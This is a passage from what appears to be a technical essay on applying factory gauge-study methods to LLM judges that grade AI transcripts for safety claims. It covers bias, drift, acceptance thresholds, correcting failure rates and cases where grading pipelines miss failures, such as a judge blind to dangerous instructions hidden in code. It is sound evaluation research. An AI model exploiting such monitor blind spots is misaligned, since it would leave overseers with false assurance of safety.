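Google advises developers to run at least two models and use their consensus to spot deterioration, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Disagreement between two judges is a useful warning, but with errors this correlated, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

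### Bias and linearity studies for graders

Factories look for these errors with separate studies. In Down and colleagues' procedure for bias, one inspector measures a part with a trusted reference value at least ten times, and the bias is the average reading minus the reference value. In their example, the reference value is 6.00 and 15 readings average 6.007. The 95% interval for the bias runs from −0.11 to 0.12, and the gauge passes because the interval includes zero.

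A grader's error differs from one transcript to the next, so the evaluator needs many reference cases rather than repeated readings of one. An expert panel scores each case, and the evaluator can call the grader once on each. The bias is the average difference between the grader's score and the panel's. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 points, the evaluator can estimate the bias to within about ±0.20 points from 100 cases and ±0.41 from 25. Correcting the bias takes few cases. In Sunkavalli's tests, a correction based on 10 human-scored essays reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167, and one based on 100 essays reduced it to 160.

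Down and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy gauge can pass the factory test even when its bias is unacceptably large, because its interval is wide enough to include zero. It is safer to set the largest acceptable bias beforehand and require the whole interval to fall within that limit.

The evaluator should also regress the differences on length, formatting and anything else the grader might reward by mistake. For a pass/fail grader, the evaluator should estimate sensitivity and specificity separately, which requires a reference set with enough violations.

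A *linearity* study checks whether the bias changes along the scale. Down and colleagues recommend at least five parts that cover the gauge's range, with at least ten readings of each. Their example has twelve:

| Reference value | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias | +0.49 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.29 | −0.62 |

The average bias over the five parts is −0.05, but the gauge reads small parts too high and large parts too low. A grader that avoids the ends of its scale similarly scores weak work too high and strong work too low. On one set of essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 36% of the human labels were in the top two of five levels. Neither Jev nor any of the three LLM judges put more than 4.2% of its labels there.

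The evaluator picks reference cases from every part of the grader's scale, with extra cases near any cut-off, and plots the differences between the grader's and the panel's scores against the panel's scores. Subtracting one offset from every score fully corrects the bias only if the plot is flat.

Noise in the panel's scores can create a false slope. The cases with the highest panel scores include some that the panel overrated by chance, so even an unbiased grader will tend to score them lower. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. To separate a real slope from a false one, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first rater's scores and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors don't depend on the grouping. The slope remained on two of the four sets,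 disappeared on one and reversed on the other.

### Noise in the human labels

Human labels can be noisy too, so a gap between the grader and a human panel may come from errors in the panel's scores. To find out, an evaluator can run a gauge study on the human raters, with at least two of them scoring every reference case independently. In Kishore's simulated data, the noise in one rater's scores has a variance of 0.391, which gives a reliability of .69. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the variance to 0.13 and raises the reliability to .87.

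If the grader's errors and the panel's are independent, the variance of the differences is the sum of the two error variances. If the differences have a variance of 1.00 and the panel's error variance is 0.13, the grader's error variance is 0.87. Random label noise doesn't shift the estimated bias, but it widens the interval around it.

Human agreement is also a fairer standard for a grader than a perfect score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares each rater with the average of the others. On one set of dialogue replies, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human labels on 61% of ratings, compared with 73% for a single human rater. On a set of long answers to questions, Gemini reached 67% and a human rater 55%. That result isn't clear evidence of good judgement, because a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer would have scored 68%.

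Adding raters doesn't reveal a mistake they all share, such as one caused by a misleading guideline. Down and colleagues allow reference values that experts or the affected parties agree on, but want the reference measurement to be more accurate than the gauge. An expert panel can come closer to that accuracy by spending more time on each transcript than routine reviewers do and by discussing disagreements after scoring independently. Another option is to build cases with known answers, as Zhu did by assembling responses from prewritten sentences. Such cases avoid labelling errors but may be easier to grade than real transcripts.

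### Regrading a fixed set to detect drift

The third companion study is about *stability*, which ASTM (2022), a standards organisation, defines as the absence of change, drift or erratic behaviour in bias over time. A gauge usually drifts through wear, but a judge model can change overnight. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
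|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams, its pupils' scores would have dropped by 133 points with no change in their writing. A developer who upgrades the grader between two versions of an AI system runs the same risk.

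A fixed reference set separates drift in the judge from changes in the evaluated system. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses saved items with frozen human labels. Changes in the evaluated system can't affect the scores on these items, so any shift must come from the judge.

Down and colleagues recommend measuring the same part three to five times every day or week and plotting the results on a *control chart*, which marks the limits of their normal variation. For a grader, the evaluator can regrade the whole reference set every week, with response caching off, and plot the average difference from the panel's scores. With 40 transcripts and the invented grader's repeat variance of 0.40, the weekly average has a standard deviation of √(0.40 / 40) = 0.10 points. The case and interaction variances do not contribute because the transcripts and the configuration are the same every week.

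Limits at three standard deviations are 0.30 points either side of the usual value and give a false alarm about once in 370 weeks. If the judge became 0.5 points harsher, the next weekly average would have a 98% chance of crossing the limit. With a shift of 0.2 points, the chance would be only 16% each week, so detection would take about six weeks on average. The evaluator should set the limits from about 20 runs at different times, because server conditions may add variation that does not appear in back-to-back calls.

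*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests CUSUM or EWMA charts, which combine evidence from successive readings and so detect small shifts sooner. It also suggests testing whether the judge still ranks the reference cases in the same order. This test can detect that a judge has become harsher on some transcripts and more lenient on others, even if its average score hasn't changed.

When the evaluator knows an upgrade is coming, a quicker method is to score the same cases with both versions and compare the paired scores. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays with three calls per version were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. The comparison should happen early because the old version may become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study.

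A fixed set can't show that the incoming transcripts have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can start to agree less with people when user behaviour or policies change. To deal with this, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) has people label about 300 newly generated items every week and compares the judge with the spread among at least three human raters instead of with a fixed threshold. An evaluator whose transcripts change over time needs a regular fresh sample as well as the fixed set.

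### When to repeat the gauge study

Down and colleagues require a measurement system to be stable before any other analysis is valid, so a gauge study no longer applies once the grader has changed. Some changes need more work than others:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Gauge, bias and linearity studies |
| Edited rubric or new definition of a violation | Human labels first, then all three studies |
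| Same model from a new provider | Several regradings of the reference set, and all three studies if the average, the ranking or the repeat noise has changed |
| New kind of transcript | All three studies, on new reference cases |
| Control-chart alarm with no known cause | The same as for a new model version |

A new model version needs a full gauge study because its noise and its average score may both differ from the old version's. Among Sunkavalli's judges, repeat variance differed by a factor of about six. Editing the rubric makes the old labels unreliable if it changes what the score means, and it may also make an old offset correction wrong. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores for the same Brazilian essays, the shifts in the judges' average scores ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

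A new provider is a less clear case because the model is nominally the same but may run in another number format or on other serving software. Sunkavalli's comparisons can't separate the effects of those differences from changes in the model itself. Regrading the reference set is a cheap first check. Sunkavalli's whole audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460, so for most evaluators the human labels will be the main expense.

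## Acceptance thresholds in manufacturing and what they imply for graders

A car factory would normally reject a gauge with the invented grader's percent GRR of 44.7%. The usual guideline comes from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an association of North American car makers and their suppliers, which publishes the manual by Down and colleagues:

| Percent GRR | Verdict | Advice |
|---|---|---|
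| Under 10% | Generally acceptable | Recommended, especially for sorting parts or for tight control of a process |
| 10% to 30% | May be acceptable for some uses | Weigh the importance of the measurement against the cost of the gauge and of repairs, and get the customer's approval |
| Over 30% | Unacceptable | Make every effort to improve the gauge, or average several readings |

The number of distinct categories should also be at least five.

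A 10% limit is very strict for a grader. The invented grader's scores have a total standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the standard deviation of the measurement error would have to stay below 0.2 points. With whole-number scores, two randomly chosen configurations would have to give a transcript the same score at least 92% of the time and differ by only one point otherwise. At the 30% limit, they could differ by one point 72% of the time.

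Down and colleagues also want an instrument that can show differences as small as a tenth of the expected variation. A rubric from 1 to 5 can't do this, because its scores span only four steps.

Directly below these guidelines, the manual cautions that using them alone as thresholds is "NOT an acceptable practice". Two reasons are that percent GRR is only an estimate and that different uses need different precision. A room thermostat with a percent GRR near 30% is good enough for comfort, but a laboratory may need a much more precise one.

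Down and colleagues also worry that suppliers will get a low percent GRR by leaving out real sources of variation or by measuring unusually varied parts. Both methods lower the invented grader's figure. On the set of blatant violations and harmless replies, its percent GRR was 24.8%, with five distinct categories, so it would not be rated "unacceptable". If the evaluator also tested only one configuration, the figure would fall to 17.6%. At temperature 0, it could be close to zero.

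The guideline has become a rule anyway. Lay (2025) reports in *AIAG–VDA Convergence* that procedures around the world now include the target of less than 10%, and that measurement system analysis ranks fourth among the major faults auditors find in car industry factories.

### The two limits don't quite agree

For a gauge at 10%, error makes up 1% of the variance, reliability is 0.99, and the gauge can distinguish 14 categories. At 30%, error makes up 9% of the variance, reliability is 0.91, and the gauge can distinguish only 4 categories (1.41 × √(0.91 / 0.09) = 4.5, rounded down).

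A gauge can distinguish five categories only if its percent GRR is about 27% or less, so a gauge at 28% "may be acceptable" by its percentage but fails the five-category requirement.

The verdict can also depend on the method of calculation. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2018) analyses a study in which three inspectors each measured the thickness of five parts twice. The range method gives a percent GRR of 32.2%, which is unacceptable. Analysis of variance on the same 30 readings attributes 8.44% of the variance to measurement error, which corresponds to a percent GRR of 29.1% and is marginal. With both methods, the gauge distinguishes only four categories.

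### Comparing the error with a tolerance

When inspectors only need to accept or reject parts, Down and colleagues compare the error with the *tolerance*, which is the distance between the smallest and largest sizes that the design allows:

tolerance ratio = 100 × 6 × error standard deviation / (upper limit − lower limit)

Suppose a cylinder must measure between 79.98 and 80.02 mm, and the gauge's error has a standard deviation of 0.0007 mm. With a multiplier of 6, the tolerance ratio is 100 × 0.0042 / 0.04 = 10.5%. With the older multiplier of 5.15, it would be 9.0%, which is below the 10% limit. The multiplier cancels in percent GRR but not in the tolerance ratio, so anyone who publishes a tolerance ratio should state which multiplier they used.

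This formula doesn't include the spread of the parts, so an evaluator could no longer make a grader look better by picking more varied transcripts.

A grading scale has no natural tolerance. An engineer can work out the limits for a cylinder from what happens to the engine when the piston is too tight or too loose, but the ends of a 1-to-10 scale are just the lowest and highest scores available. If the evaluator used them as limits anyway, the invented grader's ratio would be 6 × 0.894 / 9 = 60%. Extending the scale to 20, with the new levels reserved for harms that never occur in practice, would cut the ratio to 28% without changing any transcript's score.

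A release rule such as "at least 7" doesn't define a tolerance, because it sets only one limit and a tolerance needs two. The evaluator would have to decide how much scoring error is acceptable for the decision, which depends on the claim the score has to support.

Even in factories, a supplier can improve a gauge's ratio by negotiating a wider specification with the customer, as a reader of the trade magazine Quality Digest points out. The same reader objects that a ratio below 10% requires a tolerance at least 60 error standard deviations wide. The invented grader would need a tolerance of 54 points, but it scores on a ten-point scale.

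### The German method and the delayed joint manual

German car makers use a different manual, VDA 5, named after their industry association. It also compares error with the tolerance but counts more kinds of error. According to Lay, the analyst starts with the measuring equipment and lists the uncertainty from each source, including calibration, software and the fixtures that hold the part. The analyst combines these uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, then adds the uncertainty from the operators, the parts and the factory environment and combines everything again. The common limits are 15% of the tolerance for the equipment and 30% for the whole measurement process.

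If a process misses its limit, the first step is to improve it, which doesn't involve the customer. The second option is a risk analysis and a conditional release, which must involve the customer, as Quality Magazine's *The new VDA Volume 5 obligation and opportunity* explains.

The percentage limits are no easier to apply to graders than the AIAG tolerance ratio, but the list of uncertainties is useful. Suppose the evaluator has corrected the invented grader's bias with the help of 100 panel-scored transcripts, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.10 points in the correction:

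| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Repeat noise | 0.40 |
| Configuration | 0.10 |
| Configuration-by-case interaction | 0.30 |
| Bias correction | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.81 |

The combined standard deviation is 0.90 points. Metrologists usually double this figure to cover about 95% of errors, so a corrected score of 7 becomes 7 ± 1.8. Readers can understand this interval without knowing what percent GRR means, and it also includes the uncertainty about bias.

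The American and German associations have long planned to merge their two methods. In November 2024, the German association's quality centre, VDA QMC, expected the work to finish in the second quarter of 2026 (VDA QMC, 2024). It listed the project as inactive in 2025 (VDA QMC, 2025) and still did in March 2026 (VDA QMC, 2026). By June, it expected a new project application in the third quarter and completion at the end of 2027. The associations published a joint manual on statistical process control on 30 June 2026 (VDA, 2026), but the 10% and 30% guideline still dates from the 2010 edition.

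### Wheeler's objection to the cut-offs

The statistician Donald Wheeler has criticised the AIAG method for decades. In *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies* (Wheeler, 2011), he traces it to General Motors in the 1960s and argues that nobody ever corrected some of its basic faults. He presented most of his criticisms to the AIAG group in 1992, and says they gave him an award but changed very little.

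Wheeler, like Ermer, objects that ratios of standard deviations can be mistaken for shares of a whole. His more serious complaint is that the cut-offs aren't based on what the gauge is used for. SPC for Excel, which sides with Wheeler, could find no rationale for the 10% and 30% cut-offs, and notes that factories apply the same ones whether they divide by the total variation or by the tolerance.

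Wheeler starts from a particular use, the control chart, and asks how much measurement error weakens the signal when a process shifts. He sorts gauges into four classes by reliability:

| Class | Reliability | Percent GRR | Loss of signal | Chance of detecting a large shift within ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 to 1.0 | Up to 45% | Up to about 10% | Over 99% |
| Second | 0.5 to 0.8 | 45% to 71% | 10% to 30% | Over 88% |
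| Third | 0.2 to 0.5 | 71% to 89% | 30% to 55% | Over 91%, using four detection rules |
| Fourth | Below 0.2 | Over 89% | Over 55% | Falls quickly |

Measurement error widens the control chart's limits, so a real shift looks smaller relative to them. Its apparent size is its true size multiplied by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.80, a "large shift", defined here as three standard errors, looks like 3 × √0.80 = 2.68 standard errors, a loss of about 11%. Each new point then has a 38% chance of crossing the limit at 3 standard errors, and the chance that at least one of ten new points crosses it is 99%.

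At a reliability of 0.50, the same calculation gives 88%. At 0.20 it gives only 39%, so the third class needs three extra rules, such as flagging eight points in a row on the same side of the average. Those rules also cause more false alarms.

These classes would suit a developer who grades a new batch of transcripts every week and wants to notice when the AI system's behaviour changes. They don't help with a decision about a single transcript. *The Intraclass Correlation Coefficient* (Wheeler, 2010) separates the question of whether a gauge can show that an item meets its specification from the question of whether it can track a process over time. The classes address only the second. Wheeler had covered specifications in another column, so a reader of the 2011 article was unfair to accuse him of having no way to deal with them.

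The classes also have the same weakness as percent GRR, because reliability depends on the parts in the study. Wheeler concedes that a typical gauge study gives only a "soft estimate" of how much the parts vary, which makes any ratio based on it uncertain. The invented grader's reliability was 0.94 on the two-extremes transcripts, well inside the first class, and 0.50 on the similar ones, on the border between the second and third.

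### Does Wheeler tolerate too much error?

Wheeler (2017), in *Don't We Need Good Measurements?*, argues against the common advice to check the measurement system before charting any data. Steiner and MacKay (2017), in *We Do Need Good Measurement Systems*, reply that he would accept a gauge that contributes up to 80% of the variance and thinks testing the gauge first is probably a waste of time and money. They reject his argument and his conclusion because they think it is valuable to know how variable and how stable a measurement system is.

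In the comments, Wheeler endorsed a reader's summary of his position, which was that a factory short of time and money should chart its data first, because even a poor gauge can reveal exceptional changes if it is stable. If the chart shows no signals, the factory should then investigate the gauge.

Down and colleagues are closer to this view than the dispute suggests, because they accept a gauge without a separate re-evaluation if the control chart is stable and the total variation is acceptable.

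For LLM graders, Steiner and MacKay have the better case. Wheeler's argument depends on a stable gauge, but on a chart of weekly averages, an upgrade of the judge model would look exactly like a change in the system being graded. The cost argument is also weaker, because the invented gauge study took only 180 calls. Wheeler's criticism of the 10% and 30% limits doesn't depend on this dispute. A gauge can fail the AIAG guideline and still be good at detecting shifts. The thickness gauge is an example, since its reliability of about 0.90 puts it in Wheeler's first class.

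### The invented grader under each standard

The grader's verdict depends almost entirely on which field's convention the evaluator adopts:

| Standard | Requirement | Invented grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAG, percent GRR | Under 10%, or under 30% for some uses | 44.7% | Fails |
| AIAG, distinct categories | At least 5 | 2 | Fails |
| Educational testing | Reliability of at least 0.80 | 0.80 | Just passes |
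| Wheeler | Reliability of at least 0.80 for the first class | 0.80 | On the border of the first and second classes |

With only three configurations, the grader's percent GRR could plausibly lie anywhere between 43% and 80%. It fails the AIAG guideline across that whole range, but the other verdicts are less certain. The corresponding reliability runs from 0.82 down to 0.36, so the grader could belong to any of Wheeler's first three classes, and it is only slightly more likely than not to meet the educational standard.

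The conventional thresholds can be converted into the chance that a grader's scores put two transcripts in the wrong order. Suppose two randomly chosen transcripts each get a single score from a randomly chosen configuration. If the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, that chance is arcsin(g) / π, where g is percent GRR as a fraction and the arcsine is in radians.

| Percent GRR | Reliability | Chance of the right order | Who uses it as a limit |
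|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 97% | AIAG, for "generally acceptable" |
| 30% | 0.91 | 90% | AIAG, for "unacceptable" |
| 45% | 0.80 | 85% | Educational testing, and Wheeler's first class |
| 71% | 0.50 | 75% | Wheeler's second class |
| 89% | 0.20 | 65% | Wheeler's third class |

A grader that puts two transcripts in the right order 85% of the time may be good enough for deciding which ones a human reviewer should read first, but that accuracy is much less reassuring if a release depends on one score.

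Down and colleagues suggest averaging several readings when a gauge fails. For the invented grader, averaging repeated calls to one configuration would never be enough, because percent GRR can't fall below 33.3%. Averaging one call to each of three configurations gives 27.7%, which is under 30%, but still only four categories. Adding a fourth configuration lowers percent GRR to 24.3% and raises the number of categories to five. Getting under 10% would take 25 configurations with independent errors, and the evidence on judges' shared mistakes suggests that nobody could assemble such a panel.

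### Published graders on the factory scale

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reported intraclass correlations of 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. Subtracting each from 1 and taking the square root gives a percent GRR of about 48% and 65%. These figures count only repeat noise, but they are higher than they would be on ordinary cases because the study's answers were closely matched.

Newer judges do better, though none gets as low as 10%. Among the four 2026 models that Kiuchi and colleagues tested on counselling sessions, Fable 5 had the highest single-run correlation, 0.96 on one skill, which corresponds to 20%. For overall quality, the four models ranged from 42% to 70%. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.33, corresponds to 82%. These percentages also include only repeat noise.

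Human raters would also fail the AIAG guideline's 30% limit. In Kishore's simulated data, one human rater has a reliability of .69, or a percent GRR of 56%, and the average of three raters still has a percent GRR of 36%. Applying the guideline strictly would rule out the human panels that evaluators use to check their graders, which is a good reason not to copy the limit into AI evaluation as a pass mark. This doesn't show that the error is harmless, since a panel with a percent GRR of 36% also makes mistakes that could matter for a close decision.

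### Cut-offs proposed for LLM graders

Few researchers have proposed cut-offs for LLM graders. The February 2026 paper *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a reliability of 0.7 as its minimum for basic judging capability. That corresponds to a percent GRR of roughly 55%, so a grader could pass with nearly twice the percent GRR at which a car factory would reject a gauge.

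A limit of 0.7 doesn't measure capability just because it is familiar from psychological questionnaires. A limit on the error, measured in points, would avoid Zhu's objection to the 0.7 limit, at least for cases of similar difficulty.

Other researchers use a reliability threshold of 0.80, but they apply it to different quantities. Anand calculated how many judges it takes to reach 0.80 when ranking systems, and Sunkavalli calculated how many repeated calls it takes when scoring essays. Anand's reliability counts a judge's preference for particular systems as error, while Sunkavalli's repeat reliability leaves out all differences between judges, even though the judges' average scores were up to 219 points apart. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a grader "meets the 0.80 standard" unless the paper also states which variation it counted as error.

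Zhu and Zhang set the strictest limit, requiring their judge to agree with itself on 99% of identical requests. The equivalent percent GRR depends on how often the judge gives each verdict. For a grader that returns pass or fail, the repeat variance is half the disagreement rate, so 1% disagreement gives a variance of 0.005. If the grader flags half of all cases, the total variance is 0.25 and percent GRR is 14%. If it flags only 5%, the total variance is 0.0475 and percent GRR is 32%. The same 99% agreement could therefore be marginal or unacceptable under the AIAG guideline, and it covers only repeat noise.

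Zhu and Zhang fixed their limit before collecting the data, which is its best feature. In the car industry, Down and colleagues let the supplier and the customer agree on the final criteria, so someone who will suffer from bad measurements helps decide how much error is acceptable. A developer that grades its own AI system has no such customer unless a regulator or an outside auditor takes that role. Without one, the developer can look at the grader's results first and then choose a convention that the grader passes.

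## How much grader noise a safety claim can tolerate

Percent GRR compares a grader's error with the spread of the transcripts, but a safety claim depends on how that error compares with the distance to a limit. The invented grader's repeat noise has a standard deviation of 0.63 points. That noise moves the average score of 10,000 transcripts by only about 0.006 points, but it can decide a release that depends on one transcript reaching a pass mark of 7. The tolerable error therefore depends on the claim, and the calculation differs for a failure rate, a test with no failures, a margin below a limit and a verdict on one transcript.

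### A failure rate below a limit

Suppose a developer claims that its system breaks a rule in fewer than 2% of conversations. A pass/fail grader flags some true violations and some acceptable replies, so the rate it reports is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.985, the expected flag rate is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.015 × 0.99 = 0.0239, or about 2.4%, so a system that meets the limit appears to break it. About 62% of the flags are false alarms. Even a system that never broke the rule would have a flag rate of 1.5%.

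Grader errors can also make a system look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which misses and false alarms cancel. For this grader, that rate is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.10), or 13%. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Safety limits usually lie far below 13%, so false alarms are the main problem.

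Solving the equation for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0239 − 0.015) / 0.885 = 1.0%. The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags acceptable replies as often as it flags violations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for failure rates and requires J to be above zero.

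The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance that Lee and colleagues give for the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate, π the true rate, n the number of transcripts graded, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The labelled set contains m₀ acceptable cases and m₁ violations.

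Suppose the grader scores 10,000 transcripts, and people have labelled 400 acceptable cases and 100 violations. The corrected rate of 1.0% then has a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. About 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, 6% from the 10,000 verdicts and almost none from uncertainty in the sensitivity. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.70 = 2.2%, so the developer can't claim a rate below 2%. Grading an unlimited number of transcripts would lower the bound only to 2.1%, but labelling about 550 acceptable cases instead of 400 would lower it to 2%. These figures are rough because the specificity estimate of 0.985 is based on only six false alarms in 400 cases.

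*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same decision by moving the limit instead of correcting the rate. With this grader, a true rate at the 2% limit would give an observed rate of 0.015 + 0.885 × 0.02 = 3.27%. The method then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, so that a system with a true rate of 2% has at most a 5% chance of passing. With the labels above, the cutoff is 2.24%, so the system fails with its observed rate of 2.39%. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 2.98% and the system would pass. The paper calls this loss the "Oracle Gap", and it comes from estimating the grader's errors from a small labelled set.

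### People may do better without the grader

If people can label 500 cases, they could instead label 500 random transcripts and count the violations. With a true violation rate of 1%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.44 percentage points, lower than the 0.70 from 10,000 graded transcripts.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader beats human labels alone, given an equal number of labels and unlimited grading. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the corrected grader does better only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If the true rate is 1% and sensitivity is 0.90, specificity must be above about 0.993. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to beat human labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

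For rare failures, having people check the flags is more efficient. In the example, the grader flags about 239 of the 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm 90 of them. Dividing 90 / 10,000 by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimated violation rate of 1.0%. The calculation no longer needs specificity, because the reviewers have removed the false alarms. With the sensitivity estimated from 100 known violations, the standard error falls to 0.11 percentage points and the upper bound to about 1.2%. This takes fewer labels than the correction did, although 100 realistic violations can be hard to find.

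The best split of the labels between acceptable cases and violations also depends on the method. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, a rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues gives about 16 acceptable cases per violation in this example. An evaluator who plans to check every flag needs mostly violations, because only the grader's sensitivity is then uncertain.

### When a corrected rate is still wrong

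The correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled cases as on the system's transcripts, so violations have to be equally hard to spot in both sets. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the proportion of violations differs between the sets, while *prediction-powered inference*, an alternative that adjusts the raw rate by the average gap between grader and human labels, becomes biased.

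Suppose system A has a true violation rate of 1.0% and the grader catches 90% of its violations. System B has a true rate of 1.5%, but its violations are subtler and the grader catches only 60% of them. Including false positives, the observed rate is 2.4% for both systems. An evaluator who measured the grader's accuracy on A's transcripts and reused the result for B would report a corrected rate of 1.0% for both, although B's true rate is 50% higher.

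*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports larger differences than this with real judges. Two judge models graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a similar J for both models' answers in mathematics, 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Applying the same correction to both models' biology scores could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

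A mistake in the assumed error rates is multiplied by 1/J in the corrected rate. In Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system with its interval, and using a shared correction only if the values are close. Separate labels for each system avoid the problem but lose much of the saving. When J was low, a version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels was more stable than Rogan–Gladen. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise.

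A grader's error rates can also change over time. At MagicSchool, the company whose graders raised so many false alarms, a vendor's upgrade of one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. Rohlfs and colleagues report that the drop came from the measurement, not the product. A correction based on the old model's specificity would have produced a very high estimated failure rate.

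*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, is a good example of how to report a corrected rate. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The researchers report a sensitivity of 0.871 (61 of 70) and a specificity of 0.968 (91 of 94) for the judge on 164 labelled pairs. To calculate an interval, they resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times and drew a new sensitivity and specificity each time, so the interval includes the uncertainty in both. They also state that the correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

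### No failures in 1,000 runs

A developer may report that a system completed 1,000 test runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, provided the grader would have caught every failure.

If the grader misses 30% of failures at random, the probability that a run is flagged is 0.7 times the failure rate, so the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.3% / 0.7 = 0.43%.

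| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.33% | 1,110 |
| 70% | 0.43% | 1,430 |
| 50% | 0.60% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1.50% | 5,000 |

This claim can tolerate a lot of random error. A grader that misses half of all failures only doubles the bound, and the developer can make up for that with more runs. Calling the grader several times on each run also helps. If each call independently has a 70% chance of catching a failure, flagging a run when any of three calls flags it raises the sensitivity to 97% and lowers the bound to 0.31%.

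The sensitivity is uncertain, so the calculation should use its lower limit. For the MagicSchool grader that caught all 12 of its planted failures, that limit is 73.5%, which gives a bound of 0.41%.

None of this works if the grader misses one kind of failure every time. Suppose it always catches dangerous instructions in plain text and never catches them in code. If 30% of the planted failures in a test set were in code, its sensitivity could still be 70%. But a system that put dangerous instructions into code on all 1,000 runs would get no flags. The clean result therefore gives no bound for that kind of failure, and more runs or more calls wouldn't provide one. The figure of 0.43% applies to the overall rate only if the system's failures have the same mix of kinds as the test set.

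A gauge study on known violations can distinguish random misses from systematic ones, because repeating the grader call produces split verdicts when the misses are random and a unanimous "acceptable" when they are systematic.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automated check of their company's AI agent, which takes food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. The check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, which by the usual calculation would put the failure rate below 3%. But a person who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

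The judge model detected many problems of this type. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the contents of the cart or the order confirmation step. The judge could score only understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one scenario, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. Safe handling required checking the items already in the cart against the allergy, but the judge filed the problem under brand voice.

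The judge's scores could not have changed the result anyway, because the final pass/fail check didn't use them. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The count of zero therefore came more from a fault in the software around the judge than from the judge failing to detect problems. The evidence comes from one product, the test conversations deliberately favoured complicated orders, and one analyst reviewed the batch of 100. Even so, a study of the judge model alone would not have revealed the fault.

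Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't reveal missed failures when the observed failure rate is zero. The corrected rate is then zero or negative, whatever the sensitivity. An evaluator can test for missed failures by planting failures of each kind in the transcripts and running them through the whole pipeline, including the final check. Catching 29 out of 29 shows with 95% confidence that the pipeline catches at least 90% of failures like those.

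### A margin below a limit

Suppose a system has a measured failure rate of 3%, the limit is 5%, and the average rates from different judges have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A spread this large is easy to get, since two judges with false-alarm rates of 1% and 4% would differ by about three points on the same transcripts.

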